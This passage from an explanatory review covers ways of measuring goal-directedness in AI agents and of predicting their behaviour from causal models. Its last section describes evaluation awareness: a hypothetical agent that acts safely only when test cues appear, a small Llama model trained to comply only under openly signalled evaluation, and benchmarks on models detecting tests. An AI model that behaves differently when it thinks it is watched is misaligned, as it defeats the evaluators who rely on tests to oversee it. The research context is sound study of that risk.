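Since the researchers state the goal in advance, a model can fail the test. But the estimate of the model's ability is a new free parameter. If the model in the example also took too few measurements when asked for a single height, the simulated towers might average 16.6 cm, and its score would rise to 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. A model that holds back equally on both would appear fully goal-directed but less able. A low score may also reflect some other aim, such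 as finishing quickly, which developers often train models to do.

According to *GDM paper*, a forum comment on the study, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95% on the test and even GPT-4 scored over 70%, so the test could not show whether later models were more goal-directed. The comment adds that the method works only if success on the parts of a task predicts success on the whole.

### The choice of model and the observer

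In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score can be objective, partly because we can describe any goal at many levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that will stop its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to keep it from another mouse. In a corridor where the only food is cheddar, "wants cheddar" and "wants cheese" get the same score, because every outcome the mouse can reach satisfies both goals or neither.

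An experimenter can separate these two goals by putting brie at one end, much as Amin and Singh would redesign a maze. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment can separate all possible goals, because one can always add another condition to a goal's description.

The score also depends on the formal model. Suppose a mouse always goes left, but would fall into the same black hole whichever way it went. If the model records only where the mouse ends up, the mouse scores zero for every utility. If the model also records the route, the same mouse can score 0.69.

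Another of their examples is less convincing. They say the definition is too permissive because, in a corridor without cheese, a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one seeking cheese. But MEG gives both mice zero, which means only that their behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goal-directedness.

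Adding a second mouse makes the score much harder to compute. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, its best move depends on whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The other mouse may be reasoning the same way about the first. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer can avoid this by treating the second mouse's current policy as part of the first one's environment. The score is then computable, but it may change when the second mouse changes its behaviour.

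Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores describe how well the observer's formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. Several interpretations may be equally valid if each predicts well in its own setting. The earlier researchers would accept much of this, since they also build on Dennett and acknowledge that their results depend on the observer's choices.

However, a score that depends on stated choices can still support testable predictions. Once two observers agree on the environment, the candidate utility and what counts as an outcome, they will calculate the same score from the same behaviour. For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the cheese hypothesis predicts a left turn with probability 0.8 when the cheese is on the left and 0.2 when it is on the right. The hypothesis that the mouse likes one direction predicts no better than chance.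 Further runs under the same conditions will show which hypothesis predicts better. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the scores can be useful in this way if researchers make their assumptions clear and use the scores in suitable settings.

### From behaviour to internal states

If we could see inside a system, we might tell whether it had made a mistake about its surroundings or wanted something else. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) approach this by training a *classifier*, a program that learns to sort examples into categories.

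They begin with a definition based on behaviour. It compares how often a policy turns up when someone draws a reward function at random and finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it with how often it turns up when someone draws a policy at random:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}$$

In the two-room world, suppose each room has a random reward and the policies are exactly optimal. Half of the reward functions favour staying in room 1 and leaving room 2, and half favour the reverse. A random draw picks each of the four deterministic policies a quarter of the time, so the two favoured policies each score 0.5/0.25, or 2. "Always stay" and "always go" are optimal only if the rewards are exactly equal, so they score 0. The definition avoids the trivial result because it measures how many reward functions favour a policy, not whether any does.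 But the scores depend on how one draws the rewards. If rewards could attach to individual moves, all four policies would have positive scores.

Xu and Rivera also use *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero for most states or transitions, as a simple substitute for short descriptions. In larger problems they cannot count the reward functions, so they train a classifier to estimate the probability $p$ that a policy came from a reward function, and set $G = p/(1-p)$.

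For language models, Xu and Rivera changed the method considerably. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B further on mathematics problems, some on every word of the answers and others on only one or ten randomly chosen words. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these copies by their *activations*, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes text. When tested on copies trained with a different set of problems, the classifier still placed the one-word, ten-word and every-word models in the right order.

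This shows that the type of training leaves a trace that carries over to other data, but the connection with goals is an analogy. All the copies learned to predict words, and nobody showed that those trained on fewer words planned further ahead or pursued anything more persistently. The classifier may have learned only to detect sparse training.

Rajcic and Søgaard tried a similar approach. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then used classifiers to predict from the connection strengths which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, which Rajcic and Søgaard take as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different arrangements can achieve the same goal. However, they looked at connection strengths rather than activations, and the failure of a few classifiers does not show that the connection strengths contain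 no information about the task. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be seeking cheese only because cheese is the yellow thing in its surroundings.

### A language model's map and plan

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined evidence from behaviour and from internal states. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze, showing its position, the walls and the goal, and asked it for one move at a time. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes (7 by 7 cells) to 78.7% in the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not simply following a habit such as moving right.

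When Arghal and colleagues added a useless key, with no door to open, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. This could be interpreted as a minor goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from text about games that keys usually help.

They then trained *probes*, small networks that read information from the model's activations. One probe used the activations and a cell's coordinates to classify the cell as agent, goal, wall or empty. It was right for about 70% of cells. On mazes of one size, its accuracy was 76%, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe. The resulting maps were blurred, but on average they placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions.

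These maps allow each move to be scored against the model's apparent representation of the maze. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. A purely behavioural score such as MEG cannot distinguish between these causes.

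That figure needs a chance baseline, though. In an open grid where two of the four possible moves lead towards the goal, a given move would count as optimal nearly half the time on a map with the agent and goal placed at random. In a maze with a single route, it would do so about a quarter of the time. The model's moves were optimal on the decoded maps more often than these rough baselines predict, at 37.4% in the mazes with the most walls and 88.4% in those with few. But scoring the same moves on maps decoded from other mazes would be a better control. Overall, the real maze explained the model's moves better than the decoded map did, with averages of about 87% and 82.5%.

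Arghal and colleagues improved the second figure by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal. With three, five or ten candidates, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze. They interpret this as planning under uncertainty, which is plausible for a blurred map. But adding a candidate can never reduce the number of moves that count as right, and with enough candidates every move would count. The number of candidates is therefore a free parameter, and the improvement is evidence of uncertainty only if it exceeds what randomly chosen candidates would give.

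Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves. Using activations from after the model had reasoned about the maze, the best version predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activations from before. The earlier activations were more useful for predicting the next five moves, and the probe got all five right in 7.3% of cases. Guessing each move at random would succeed in 0.1% of cases, but this is a weak baseline for long plans because paths through a maze often continue in a straight line. If each move repeated the previous one 70% of the time, guessing "right" five times would succeed in about 6% of cases.

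### What a flexible decoder can find

A probe, like a utility function, can fit without showing anything about the system. GPT-OSS-20B's activations at each point in the text consist of 2,880 numbers, so a linear probe can split 2,881 examples into any two groups, even ones chosen by coin toss, as long as the examples have no special alignment. Testing the probe on new examples, as Arghal and colleagues did, deals with this problem.

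A probe can predict new examples correctly by solving the task itself. If a model's activations contain a copy of the maze, a powerful enough probe could use that copy to work out the shortest path to the goal, or equally to the bottom left corner. Neither result would show that the model had planned the path or wanted to reach its end.

Arghal and colleagues took precautions against the probe solving the maze itself. Their plan probe had to output all ten moves at once, so it could not use its earlier answers to guess the later ones. They also varied its size, reasoning that a larger probe should do better if it were solving the maze. A four-layer probe did not consistently beat a two-layer one. This is some evidence that the information was already in the activations, though a larger probe trained on only 3,000 runs might also do worse because it had learned accidental details of those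 runs. Asking the same probe for the path to an arbitrary corner would test more directly whether it was solving the maze. If it did equally well, its success with the path to the goal would not be evidence of what the model was aiming for.

A stricter test is to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such interventions to distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one. Arghal and colleagues ran a preliminary version. They replaced some of the model's activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, so that a different move was optimal. In 456 attempts, replacing activations in a single layer never changed the move, even where the probes had decoded the map. Replacing them in every layer did change it, either at the text describing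 the maze or just before the model's answer. But replacing all the activations for the maze is much like giving the model a different maze, so it doesn't show which part of the internal state, if any, represents the goal.

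## Predicting an agent in an environment it has not met

Most observers cannot rewrite an agent's internal states and must predict what it will do in one environment from a record of what it did in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, works out how much they can predict under assumptions favourable to the observer. It assumes that the agent is optimal by its own model of the world, that the observer sees how much utility the agent gets, and that the agent is *grounded* in its training environment, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each action there are correct.

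These assumptions remove most of the freedom that makes trivial rationalization possible. The observer cannot adjust the utility, the planner or the agent's beliefs about training. The only unknown is what the agent believes about why its actions have the effects they do, but this still leaves many predictions undecided.

### Two models of the same clinic

Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's view as a *structural causal model*, which has an equation that computes each observed variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over hidden factors. An *intervention* replaces one of the equations with a constant. Suppose low air pressure causes rain and also moves a barometer's needle. Forcing the needle to "fair" then doesn't affect the rain. In a model where the needle controls the weather, forcing it would prevent rain. Both models can fit years of weather records if nobody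 touched the needle during those years.

In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, say a tablet and an injection, for patients whose blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. The patients fall into five equally common types, which the AI cannot tell apart. The table shows which treatments work for each type in training. It also shows which would work, according to two different models, if a second drug held everyone's blood pressure at level 1.

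| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Works in training | Works at level 1, model A | Works at level 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Injection | Injection | Injection |
| 2 | 0 | Injection | Neither | Tablet |
| 3 | 0 | Tablet | Injection | Tablet |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Injection | Tablet |

In training, the injection cures 60% of patients and the tablet 40%. Models A and B both predict these rates, so records from the training clinic cannot show which model the AI has. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure, an AI with model A expects the injection to cure 80% and the tablet 20%, so it gives the injection. An AI with model B expects the tablet to cure 80% and the injection 40%, so it gives the tablet.

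The record does limit how far the injection can lead or trail the tablet. Types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, already have blood pressure at level 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. In every grounded model, the injection cures both types and the tablet cures only one, which adds 0.2 to the injection's lead. For the other 60%, training gives no information about either treatment at level 1. The injection's overall lead therefore lies between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, if the tablet would cure all of them and the injection none, and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, if the reverse is true.

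Bellot and colleagues report these bounds. Without any data, either lead could be as low as −1. The observer can exclude the tablet or the injection only if the other's lowest possible lead is above zero. Both lowest possible leads are negative, so the observer can exclude neither.

### Weak and strong predictability

An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision because no model compatible with the record makes that decision optimal. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. If the agent has only two treatments to choose from, the two definitions are equivalent.

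The theorem gives an exact condition for weak predictability when an intervention fixes some variables at the value $z$. Let $c$ be what the agent observes before deciding. For each decision $d$, let $m_d$ be the share of training cases in which the agent observed $c$ and the fixed variables already had the value $z$. Let $y_d$ be the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $u_d$ be the share of cases in which the fixed variables had some other value. The observer can exclude a decision $d^*$ if and only if, for some other decision $d$,

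$$\frac{m_d\,y_d}{m_d+u_d} > \frac{m_{d^*}\,y_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{m_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}$$

The left side is the lowest value that a grounded agent could expect from $d$, and the right side is the highest it could expect from $d^*$. The formula treats $d$ as failing and $d^*$ as succeeding in every case counted in $u$. If the agent observes nothing before deciding, both denominators equal 1, and the injection's lowest lead is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, as before.

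Suppose instead that 70% of patients naturally had level 1, and that the injection cured all of those and the tablet half. The injection would then cure at least 70% of all patients. The tablet would cure at most 65%, which is half of the 70% plus all of the remaining 30%. Every grounded and optimal AI would therefore give the injection. When the condition fails, there are always two models that fit the record but have different best decisions, so further analysis of the same record cannot settle which decision is best.

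The formula uses only the results of each treatment, not the AI's own choices, and the observer can learn those results if the AI sometimes tried both treatments. A statistician who wanted to know the better treatment for patients on the second drug would get the same bounds. Inferring the AI's choice from the best treatment relies entirely on the assumptions that the AI is grounded and optimal.

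### What widens or narrows the bounds

Bellot and colleagues relax their assumptions one at a time in the medical example.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest lead of injection | Lowest lead of tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, second drug fixes blood pressure | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
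| No second drug, but 90% of the new patients have level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The last row is an instance of a general theorem that no record of an agent's behaviour rules out any decision if the agent knows only that some mechanism has changed. The row above it, for patients at level 1, uses an inexact formula, so a better analysis might rule out more decisions.

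An agent that ignores small differences is also harder to predict. If the AI ignored differences below 0.1, the injection's guaranteed lead of 0.05 in the 70% case would not determine its choice.

Data from a second environment can narrow the bounds. Suppose the new environment fixes both blood pressure and diet, and only 40% of the original patients have both at the required values. If the injection cures three quarters of them and the tablet one quarter, the injection's lowest possible lead is 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.4. Suppose the AI is also grounded in a clinic that fixes everyone's diet, where 80% of patients have the required blood pressure and the cure rates among them are the same. The lowest possible lead is then 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, which rules out the tablet.

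Knowing causes also helps. If exercise fully explains why people with different blood pressure respond differently to treatment, then among people who exercise equally, those with level 1 blood pressure can stand in for those with other levels.

Some claims about an agent's beliefs remain untestable even with exact grounding. An observer might ask whether the AI thinks that patients of one sex would have done equally well had they been of the other sex. If these patients' average utility in training is 0.7, the AI could believe that the change would make a difference of anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. This range is always 1 wide and includes zero, so an observer could never tell from behaviour in training that the AI believes it is treating patients unfairly.

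### Recovering a model from a competent agent

We can learn much more from an agent that performs well in many settings. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that knows how its environment has changed and does nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of interventions. They prove that an observer who knows the agent's utility function can use the agent's choices to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment.

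The method is to mix interventions in different proportions and find where the agent changes its choice. Suppose a traveller takes an umbrella only when rain is more likely than not. We tell her that a machine will prevent rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. If she gives rain a probability of 0.8 without the machine, she stops taking the umbrella when $q$ reaches 0.375, because $0.8(1-q)$ is then one half. From that switching point we can calculate her original probability of 0.8. Similar experiments on the causes of rain would show which of them matter and how they affect each other.

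The theorem covers almost all decision problems in which the best choice depends on the environment but does not affect it, such as whether to carry an umbrella in case of rain. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions after an intervention.

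Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The observer sets goals with up to $n$ stages, which may offer alternative ways to succeed. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If the agent doesn't randomize, its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of

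$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here too, the observer looks for the point at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with a probability the observer doesn't know. The robot can press a red button, which means it succeeds if the door opens at most $r$ times in ten attempts, or a green button, which means it succeeds if the door opens more than $r$ times. An optimal robot presses green until $r$ reaches the median number of openings, then presses red. If it switches to red at $r = 7$, the probability that a push opens the door is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

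Long goals can make up for poor performance when inferring a transition probability $P$ from an agent's behaviour. With $P = 0.7$ and goals of up to 101 stages, the behaviour of an agent that does only half as well as possible still determines $P$ to within 0.092. The behaviour of an agent that cares only about the next step places no bound on any transition probability, however well the agent performs. To have the best chance of reaching a state at the next step, it must pick the action more likely to lead there, which is the same action whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

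Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. It still differs from theorems that fit beliefs and utilities to any consistent set of choices. Richens and colleagues note that those theorems may assign a world model even to an agent that acts at random. A random agent would fail badly at long goals, so it would not meet the condition of their own theorem.

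Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomize or see only part of their environment. For the result to hold, a randomizing agent must perform more than half as well as the best possible agent, because one that tossed a coin to choose between the red and green buttons would perform at least half as well and reveal nothing. The goals must also refer to the environment's actual states, because an agent can achieve goals about its observations alone without knowing the states behind those observations.

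### How competent a real agent is

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents meet such a condition for every goal. They prove that if an agent is not optimal, and its choices depend only on the goal and the current state, it falls below any fixed standard on some long enough goal. Small losses multiply, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible at each of 100 stages does only 37% as well as possible overall.

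Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time and keep those for which the agent's choices are consistent with the known probability. The errors for these transitions are small partly because the transitions were selected for agreement. A maze experiment provides better evidence. The agent consistently fetched a key and opened a door when these were placed at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed.

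Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent performs badly in an environment, an interpreter can construct a false model of that environment in which the same policy performs well. The model with the imaginary punishment is an example, because the left-turning machine performs well in it.

### Why the results agree

Competence across many interventions is enough to determine an AI's causal model, but behaviour in one clinic is not. These results are compatible because they require competence in different settings. Bellot and colleagues require it only in training, where models A and B lead to the same cures. Richens and Everitt require it after many interventions, including fixing everyone's blood pressure. After that intervention, if model A is true, an AI that believes model B will give the tablet to patients on the second drug and cure 20% instead of 80%.

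Varying the goals does not fully substitute for varying the environment. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can achieve every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An AI could therefore excel at every task in the original clinic and still be wrong about what the second drug would do. The same need for variety arose with rewards, where adding a second environment could resolve ambiguities that remained with only one.

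Someone also has to establish that the agent is competent. Testing it after every intervention would leave no new interventions to predict, so predicting its behaviour after an untested one means assuming that it will still be competent. The result about goals requires less testing, because its proof uses only a small set of goals. The recovered model can then help to predict what the agent will do for other goals in the same environment, provided the agent remains competent.

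### Tests that a system can recognize

All these results assume that testing does not change how the agent behaves. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops this assumption. In one example, an agent must cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails along the bridge, but only half of the layouts outside the tests do. One possible agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. More tests with guardrails would not distinguish the two agents.

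The general argument has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour in only finitely many situations.
- The system's behaviour may depend on cues that are more common in tests than elsewhere.
- Two possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation and to different behaviour in some others.

Every test result then has the same probability under both objectives, so no result can favour one of them.

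The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption and follows from it even without cues. The cues matter because they make that assumption plausible for large sets of tests. If a system can recognize tests in general, adding more tests of the same kind won't expose the difference. Santos-Grueiro presents the argument as a limit on what tests can establish, not as evidence that existing systems have hidden objectives. To show that such a system is possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit.

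The strength of the cues also limits how much behaviour can change. Let $I$ be the mutual information between what the system sees and whether a test is under way, measured with natural logarithms. If tests and ordinary use are equally common, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most

$$\sqrt{2I}$$

If the cues let a system guess correctly 60% of the time, $I$ is about 0.02, and the largest possible difference is about 0.2. If nothing distinguishes tests from ordinary use, $I$ is zero and the system must behave the same way in both.

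Current language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which models scored up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 when the transcripts showed an AI acting as an agent. A score of 0.83 means that, given a random test transcript and a random ordinary one, the model rates the test as more test-like 83% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied distinguished tests from deployment in some of its internal layers. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

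An agent can recognize a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) therefore argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the benchmarks measure.

### Predicting before looking

An interpreter who waits to see what the medical AI does with patients on the second drug can use model A to explain the injection or model B to explain the tablet. Committing to model A in advance does not make it fit the training record any better, but it means that the result could contradict the model. Transfer tests in perception work the same way, and the Lucas critique is a warning about models that have not passed such a test.

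When the theorem rules out a decision, the prediction tests many causal models at once. In the case where 70% of patients naturally had level 1, no grounded and optimal AI that valued recovery would give the tablet. If the AI gave it anyway, attributing a different causal model to it would not explain the choice. The AI would have to be wrong about the training clinic, choose badly or want something other than recovery, and the observation would not show which.

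A successful prediction is evidence only against explanations that imply different behaviour. If evaluators remove the guardrails and the agent still avoids the lava, they can rule out that it relied on the guardrails. To rule out that it recognizes the tests by the size of the grid, they would have to vary the grid size too.
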